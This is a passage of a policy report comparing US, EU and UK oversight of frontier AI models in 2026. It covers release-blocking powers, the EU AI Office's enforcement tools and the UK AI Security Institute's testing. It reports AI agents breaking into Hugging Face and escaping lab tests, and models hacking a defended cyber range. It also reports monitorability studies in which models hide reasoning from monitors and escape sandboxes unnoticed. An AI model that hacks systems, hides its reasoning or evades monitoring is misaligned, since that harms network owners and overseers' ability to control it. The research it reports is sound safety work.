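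The FRONTIER Act could stop the release, but it does not guarantee the government an early warning. A laboratory finding does not fit any of the July bill's four types of incident, because nobody has stolen the model's weights, suffered harm, lost control of the model or been deceived by it. An early warning would therefore depend heavily on the licensed evaluator requesting the right records. The company must include the results of its risk assessments in its report on the model, but it could publish that report on the day of release.

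If the evaluator learned of the problem on 10 February and judged it an imminent catastrophic risk on 12 February, it would have until 15 February to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary might give the company a few days to repair the safeguard and then serve a provisional order on 20 February, which would stop the release on 1 March. If the company did repair the safeguard, the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk was no longer imminent.

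If the company fought the order, it could wait until 2 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary could take until 1 April to decide. The provisional order would expire on 6 April, leaving the Secretary only five days to issue a final order. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, so missing that deadline might mean losing the power to keep the model off the market.

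Under Warner's September bill, the government would have the model by 15 January. Its testers would have had 24 days with the model before the company discovered the weakness, and might have found it first. Under his July bill, they would have received the model on 8 February, leaving three weeks to test it before the release. A 72-hour reporting deadline would require a report by 11 February, but with a 30-day deadline the report could come as late as 10 March, nine days after the release.

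Early access alone would not give officials the power to delay a release. Under the July bill, the company could release the model on 1 March even if the NSA was halfway through its work. Officials could warn grid operators and press the company to wait, which might be enough if the company was worried about its reputation. Otherwise, officials would need another legal power to delay the release.

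Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the model and its safeguards before release. If CAISI found the same weakness and recommended a delay, the company could publish the recommendation, explain why it disagreed and still release the model on 1 March. If CAISI had not finished testing by its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting.

Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would go to court. They would have at most three weeks from the company's discovery, and less if officials heard about it late. Before anyone outside the company had used the model, the judge would have to decide whether a grid attack was imminent. The company could argue that an attack was possible but not imminent. The government would reply that a ruling made after the model was public could not undo an attack.

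In this example, the FRONTIER Act gives officials the strongest legal power, and Warner's September bill gives them the earliest look at the model. A law combining the two would be more likely to prevent the release than either bill alone, because officials would have both the evidence and the authority to act on it.

### Cruz's objection and the stalled Senate talks

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would keep trying but did not expect Congress to return until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

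The objection stopped the bill without showing how many senators supported it. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who had joined Warner's request, replied that Congress needed safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). This is a fair argument against waiting for proof of a disaster, but it is less persuasive as a case for passing this bill without debate, since a new safety board with compulsory access to companies' most valuable secrets deserves some scrutiny.

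Cruz had tried to restrict state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove his provision from a budget bill, according to *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (Roll Call, 2025). By September 2026 he was also negotiating a federal safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who considered the bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

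The negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz's objection to Warner's bill is therefore weak evidence that he opposes all federal safety rules. He may have preferred his own bill, which would have overridden state AI laws, as many Republicans wanted.

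A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The standard could adapt as the technology changed, because courts would ask what a careful developer would have done at the time. It would also cover dangers that no statute had listed. But a developer might not know whether its precautions were sufficient until a court decided, perhaps years after an accident. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, the duty would need to be combined with testing and a power to stop the model.

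Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators soon differed over how far the bill should go. On 16 September, a coalition urged Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to let the government rather than companies set binding safety standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than federal law. The last request was hard to reconcile with the negotiators' plan to override state laws.

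Newsquawk, a financial news service, later relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators were close to proposing a bill but put their agreement on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. The account relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear which provision caused the problem. If the account is accurate, a company the bill would regulate had enough influence to delay it.

### Which committee would oversee the overseer

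Senators have also disagreed about whether to create a new committee for AI. This affects the choice of agency, because a committee that wants influence over AI has a reason to favour an agency it already oversees. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, and Warner's Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA, which had the central role in his July bill. Putting the Energy Department in charge would involve a different set of senators.

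The House has a similar overlap. H.R. 9925 went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Under Section 8 of the bill, four committees, two in each chamber, would receive notices of emergency orders, but neither chamber's intelligence committee would. The senators with the most experience overseeing secret intelligence might therefore have to rely on colleagues to learn why the government had stopped a model.

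A single Senate committee could build a specialist staff, hear classified evidence and follow one agency's work over several years. With subpoena power, it could also compel answers to questions like those Anthropic left unanswered in August. But existing committees would have to give up some authority, and their chairs can slow a bill they dislike. A new committee would also need time to hire staff and agree on its jurisdiction. Congress could pass a frontier AI law without settling this dispute if the law named one agency to act and specified which committees must receive the agency's reports.

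## The European Union's AI Office: one supervisor with legal powers

The European Union has already settled who supervises general-purpose AI models, a question that divides Congress. Article 88 of its AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise them and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes to it, take it off the European market and fine its developer. Developers do not need the Office's permission to release a model.

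The Act calls companies that place a model on the EU market "providers". The rules apply to providers wherever they are based, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission. A provider in San Francisco or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris.

### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The Act sets basic rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took at least 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that officials will base their enforcement on them.

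The stricter class is for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a failure or misuse could cause harm across the Union. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. A model also belongs if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, however little compute it used.

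The presumption applies from a tenth of the American states' threshold, so it could cover many of the 2026 Claude models that fall below the states' threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the Office should often hear about a model while it is still in training.

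Under Article 52, a provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. For example, if a start-up used 1.2 × 10^25 operations on a training run that went badly, the resulting model might be worse than free models a tenth of its size. The company could send its test results to the Commission and ask for the model not to be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission were not persuaded, the model would stay on the public list of models with systemic risk.

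The opposite case matters more for safety. A developer might train an excellent hacking model with only 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission could designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria the Commission can consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate.

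Recital 111 calls for adjusting the compute figure as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can do this without a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can raise or lower the figure, unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act.

This is probably the best of the tests in force in late 2026, because designation can cover an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. But somebody in Brussels has to notice the model first, and it may come from a company the Office has never dealt with.

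### What the provider must do, and the Code of Practice

All providers have basic duties under Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

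Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluate** the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Assess and mitigate** systemic risks that may come from its development, its release or its use.
- **Report** serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
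- **Secure** the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's break-in to a database may not qualify if it does no lasting damage, much as the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's definition. However, the AI Office can open an inquiry without an incident report, and California's emergency office has no comparable power.

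Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for each company to write a framework stating which risks it will accept, how it will measure them and what it will do when a model comes too close to the limit.

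A provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard with legal weight. Companies are presumed to comply only if they follow such a standard, so the Office could still find that a Code signatory's safety work fell short. Providers that reject the Code have the same duties and must prove by other means that they meet them.

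*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta's refusal does not exempt it from any legal obligations, but it means the Office has to assess Meta's methods from scratch instead of checking them against an agreed text.

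The Code and the White House accord share a weakness: each company largely sets its own limits. But in Europe a public authority can read the companies' frameworks, reject a lenient one, and fine a company that will not improve it.

### An enforcement case from alert to fine

In a hypothetical case, a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover has been selling a model in the EU for two months. Experts on the scientific panel discover that a user with modest skills can get the model to plan and carry out an attack on a water company's control system.

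The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned statement that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Office does not have to act on an alert, and it can start a case without one, for example after a complaint or a news report.

Officials then ask the developer for its documentation and any further information they need, such as the results of its cyber tests and the date its staff first saw the problem. They may first meet the company for a "structured dialogue". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the enforcement system, because a company that stays silent or gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine for that alone.

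If the answers are inadequate, or if the panel has raised an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts, including panel members, and require the developer to provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. No American agency can compel such access for a safety test. In this case, the testers repeat the attack on a simulated water plant and succeed in most attempts.

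The Commission can now tell the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under the Act these are requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The Commission must give the developer time to respond, normally at least ten working days, but can shorten this in an emergency. The developer might offer to block the dangerous prompts and let the Office test the fix. The Commission could then make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

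If the developer refuses, or if it broke the rules deliberately or negligently, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation under the three American state laws is $1 million. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

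The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. A model developer with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is unlikely for a paperwork error.

The power to withdraw a model has two practical limits. A European order covers only the European market, so the developer could keep selling the same model in the United States, and attackers there could use it against a water company in Spain. If the developer had published the model's weights, a recall could stop new official downloads but not retrieve the copies already on people's computers.

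The Act also sets no deadline for completing a case. An official who saw an urgent danger could go from questioning a company to restricting its model within weeks, but only if the company cooperated and the Office had testers available. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a clearer procedure for emergencies.

### National authorities and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office supervises models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build with them. If a bank in Milan uses a frontier model in its own lending software, Italian authorities supervise the software and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Italian authorities suspect that the software discriminates but cannot get the information they need about the model, they can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office must supply what it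 considers relevant within 30 days. An American bank examiner or medical regulator who suspects a flaw in a model has no equivalent office to ask.

The split is less clear when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. EU legislators revised these rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began.

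It gives the AI Office exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own model or one from the same corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some systems built on in-house models, namely those in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and some used by police, border agencies, financial institutions and courts. An authority that suspects a breach by a system under the Office's control can ask the Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

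The Omnibus also gives the Office new powers over these systems without changing the articles on models. The result is a little odd:

| Power | Over a model | Over the same company's system built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information and technical access | Yes | Yes |
| Enter offices in the EU and copy records | No | Yes |
| Make a company's promises binding | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Yes | Yes |
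| Daily penalties until the company complies | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |

For the developer with €20 billion in turnover, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. Officials could use it to force the company to hand over records about its chatbot, but not about the underlying model, where a dangerous capability would be. The Office may use what it collects in a chatbot inspection for the purposes of the Act as a whole, so some evidence might carry over to a model case, though a company would probably contest that. It would have been simpler to give the Office the same powers over chatbots and models.

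The Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the duties of frontier developers, but it removed the Commission's power to approve the Code of Practice through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and providers can still rely on it.

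### The first four months

By 31 July, two days before its powers began, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). On 24 August the Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) describes them as a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation.

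The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is slightly confusing because in the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a "simple request" is one that a company may decline to answer. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the letters less simple than their title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

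Not every leading developer received the August questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that officials had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This was a reasonable way to save staff time, but it meant that the companies with the most capable models might face the least formal scrutiny.

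The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

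By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer, unlike Casar, the member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic in August.

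Even so, the Office's only public actions by early December were questions and warnings. It had not announced a fine or restricted a model. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Office may have obtained changes privately, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will use its stronger powers.

### Models still inside the laboratory

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the hardest legal problem in these cases, which is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Legal experts disagree, and the Act's text supports both sides.

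The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, the exclusion applies to an unreleased model in a hacking test. It has a sensible purpose, since a university should not have to file a safety report on every experiment.

However, Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duties began only at release. The preamble to the Act also exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the position that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

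The Commission's case against OpenAI would therefore be strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on the European market during the break-in, and weakest for the unreleased model that took part. Cornelißen adds that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. If the Commission fined a developer over an unreleased model, the Court of Justice would probably have to decide whether the Act covers such models, which could take years.

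The Office would get some information once a company released the model, because the required documentation must describe its training, testing and evaluation results. That should include any break-in during testing. But a developer that kept its most capable model in-house might never produce this documentation. The Office might still learn that such a model existed from the two-week notice required for models above 10^25 operations, if the developer accepted that the duty applied to it. Legislators could have fixed this in the Omnibus but did not. One sentence extending Article 55 to unreleased models above the threshold would remove most of the doubt.

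### Staff, pressure from Washington and European firms

Critics have long complained that the Office has too few experts. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts differ slightly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people across the two teams, and Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reports 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Even if all 72 people the official counted on those teams worked full-time on the companies that received questions in August, there would be little more than two per company.

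McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but these are subject to the same budget process, so the requirement does not guarantee funding for staff. Meanwhile, the Omnibus has given the Office more chatbots and online platforms to supervise.

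There are good replies to this criticism. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Office can also call on the scientific panel's 60 members and on its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists new channels through which whistleblowers and businesses that build on a model could alert officials to problems they would otherwise miss. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group that wants stronger enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sound advice, though it makes the Office more likely to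 be surprised by a smaller company.

Political pressure may be harder to deal with. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it would pay "a very big price". A €600 million fine on an American AI developer would probably get the same response. The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so the people who approve its decisions must also consider tariffs and defence. Before August, SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission's president, urging her to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve".

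The Google fine is evidence that the Commission will penalise an American company even when it expects retaliation. Its August questions went to companies on three continents, which makes it harder to portray the AI Act as a way to punish successful American companies. But pressure from Washington could influence smaller decisions that outsiders don't see, such as whether to accept a weak promise from a developer instead of ordering a fix. Publishing the reasons for closing a case would help. The Omnibus requires this when the Office accepts binding promises about an AI system, but it left the rules for models unchanged.

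The complaint that the Act burdens European firms is mostly about parts of it other than the duties on model providers. The Omnibus attributes higher-than-expected costs to late standards and unprepared national authorities for high-risk systems. The duties on systemic risk fall on a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. A European start-up that builds an app on someone else's model usually has no duties as a model provider.

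Europe's own model developers have a better case. A small company that trains a model with 10^23 operations has to write documentation and a copyright policy, which takes up a larger share of its staff than of Google's. The Act already limited fines for small companies that make AI systems to the lower of the two maximum amounts, and the Omnibus extended that limit to mid-sized ones. Smaller model developers still face whichever amount is higher. Giving the lower limit to those whose models pose no systemic risk would reduce safety very little.

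The Act may reduce costs for the much larger number of European firms that buy access to frontier models. It entitles them to information about a model's capabilities and limits that they could not easily get by negotiating with OpenAI or Google, and they can complain to the AI Office if a provider withholds it.

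## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute: expert testing without regulatory power

The UK's AI Security Institute has many specialists but no legal power over developers, roughly the reverse of the EU's AI Office, which has strong legal powers but few specialists. In the first two days of December 2026, the institute published evidence that leading models could break into a well-defended network and were becoming harder to monitor, but no British authority had a duty to act on it.

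### Access by agreement

The government created the institute in November 2023, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's current budget of $15 million.

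An outsider cannot easily tell which minister is responsible for the institute. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since abolished. The Cabinet Office's October 2026 press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, lists four public bodies, including the institute.

At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but no law requires them to. The AI Security Institute has nevertheless studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting technical talent despite lower pay. They also warn that its access is under threat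 because it depends on the laboratories' goodwill.

The institute can give its findings to the developer, which may fix a weakness before launch. It also advises ministers and publishes some results. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety.

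### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or models can practise attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of these simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

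The institute then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. A model therefore had to find a weakness that nobody had left there on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

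| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

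Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses the test's limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team watched the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real security team might well notice an intruder that needed 15 hours. But OpenAI's models also had some of their safeguards off when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the test resembles conditions that have already led to a real attack.

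OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking at launch. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

Outside confirmation is valuable because a company may have commercial reasons to understate a danger or exaggerate its model's abilities. But OpenAI wrote the definition, applied it and decided which safeguards made the release acceptable. The institute could only say whether it agreed about the model's abilities.

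The institute also had little time. According to Constantin, it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the institute published its results on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra had been out since early September.

### Monitors that miss more

Developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes down as it works. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, gives the main numbers.

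Researchers first measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's working cannot check steps the model never writes down.

The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can do this when told to, and the institute gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

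In another experiment, the institute tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. The institute used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts Mythos made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

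Monitoring is therefore still useful, but the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own. Its earlier report from May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might get harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these changes were happening faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) similarly concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

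The newest model in the sandbox test, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The institute did not disclose who made it. Withholding the developer's name probably helps the institute get early access to models, but it also means that a bank or hospital cannot ask the developer what it has done about the problem.

The institute acknowledges that an AI system also did not behave as intended during one of the institute's own tests. A reporting law that applies only to developers might not cover such a case.

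### Who had to respond

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their cyber risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. This is good advice, but it puts the work on potential victims, and a hospital with old equipment may need weeks to install a patch safely.

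The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave the prime minister their assessment on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also thought, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

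Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no frontier AI law allowed him to order either company to do anything.

Any legal duty to act on the findings came from foreign law. If GPT-6.2 Astra is on the European market and in the "systemic risk" class, EU law requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk, and the AI Office could open a case based on the British results. California can sue OpenAI if the company breaks its own published safety plan. Neither authority is required to act on the British findings or to protect British hospitals.

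### The promised law and the existing regulators

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

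Since 2023, the British government has relied on existing regulators to apply their own laws to AI. The Information Commissioner can investigate misuse of personal data, the medicines regulator covers AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises firms that use models in lending or advice. They face much the same limits as their American counterparts.

Financial regulators could gain limited oversight of some model developers. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, which brings the supplier's services to banks under regulators' direct supervision. The Treasury could in principle designate a model developer that many banks relied on. But the law is meant to keep those services running, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model whose hacking ability made it dangerous.

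The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no defined limits on acceptable risk, no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt a release. Britain therefore lacks most of what it would need for the six oversight tasks, apart from testing. The committee also called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The government does not have to accept these recommendations, but by convention it replies within two months.

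Ministers have moved more cautiously. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, writes that October's measures included changes to legislation and a new incident response. On 30 November Burnham set out principles including control, transparency and independent verification, and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027. Four days later the chair of the technology committee called for urgent regulation because of AI's threat to encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). But Modern Robotics' *Encryption warning* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that ministers have ruled out a new AI law for now.

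An international agreement could achieve more than a British law alone, since American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models. But Britain would still need its own law before its officials could enforce the agreement. Passing one now would also give Burnham a working example to show the other G20 leaders.

### The international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar institutes, often with British help. The international network of such bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

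The members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. An early exercise used one of Meta's freely available Llama models. In later ones, the members tested models in several languages and examined agents for risks such as fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. This work is useful because small choices about prompts or tools can change a model's score, and governments cannot agree on what level of ability is dangerous if they measure it differently.

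The network cannot demand access to a model, set a binding standard or require a member to act on a test result. Most of its members lack these powers at home too. The main exception is the European Commission, whose AI Office can compel access to models. EU law lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but the British institute might not qualify because it is not a regulator.

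### Whether the tester should have legal powers

Keeping the institute separate from any regulator has advantages. Its tests used versions of the models with safeguards off, and a company's lawyers might hesitate to give those to a body that could fine the company. A law can compel a developer to supply a model, but it is harder to compel engineers to help at short notice when a test goes wrong.

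The institute can also change its methods quickly. The Astra models beat Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build, the first time they tried it. If Parliament had made that range the legal test for a safe model, the test would have needed replacing almost immediately.

But companies are least likely to cooperate when they expect a bad result. A company can refuse to share its model, or share it only a few days before launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were already getting far less time with models before release. The published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other laboratories' models too, but it cannot require them to take part. A tester that depends on companies for access also has a reason to be tactful in public.

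The government could give the institute a legal right to test models without making it the regulator. Britain does something like this with air accidents. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel evidence but cannot ground an airline. It sends safety recommendations to the aviation regulator and others, who must reply within 90 days. The institute could send serious findings to the developer and a named regulator, with a deadline of days to respond. The regulator could have the power to delay a release.

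This would probably reduce developers' informal cooperation with the institute, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI and Microsoft have both proposed compulsory government testing in the United States, and the leading developers already face the AI Office's powers in Europe. They would find it awkward to argue that a British right to test was intolerable.

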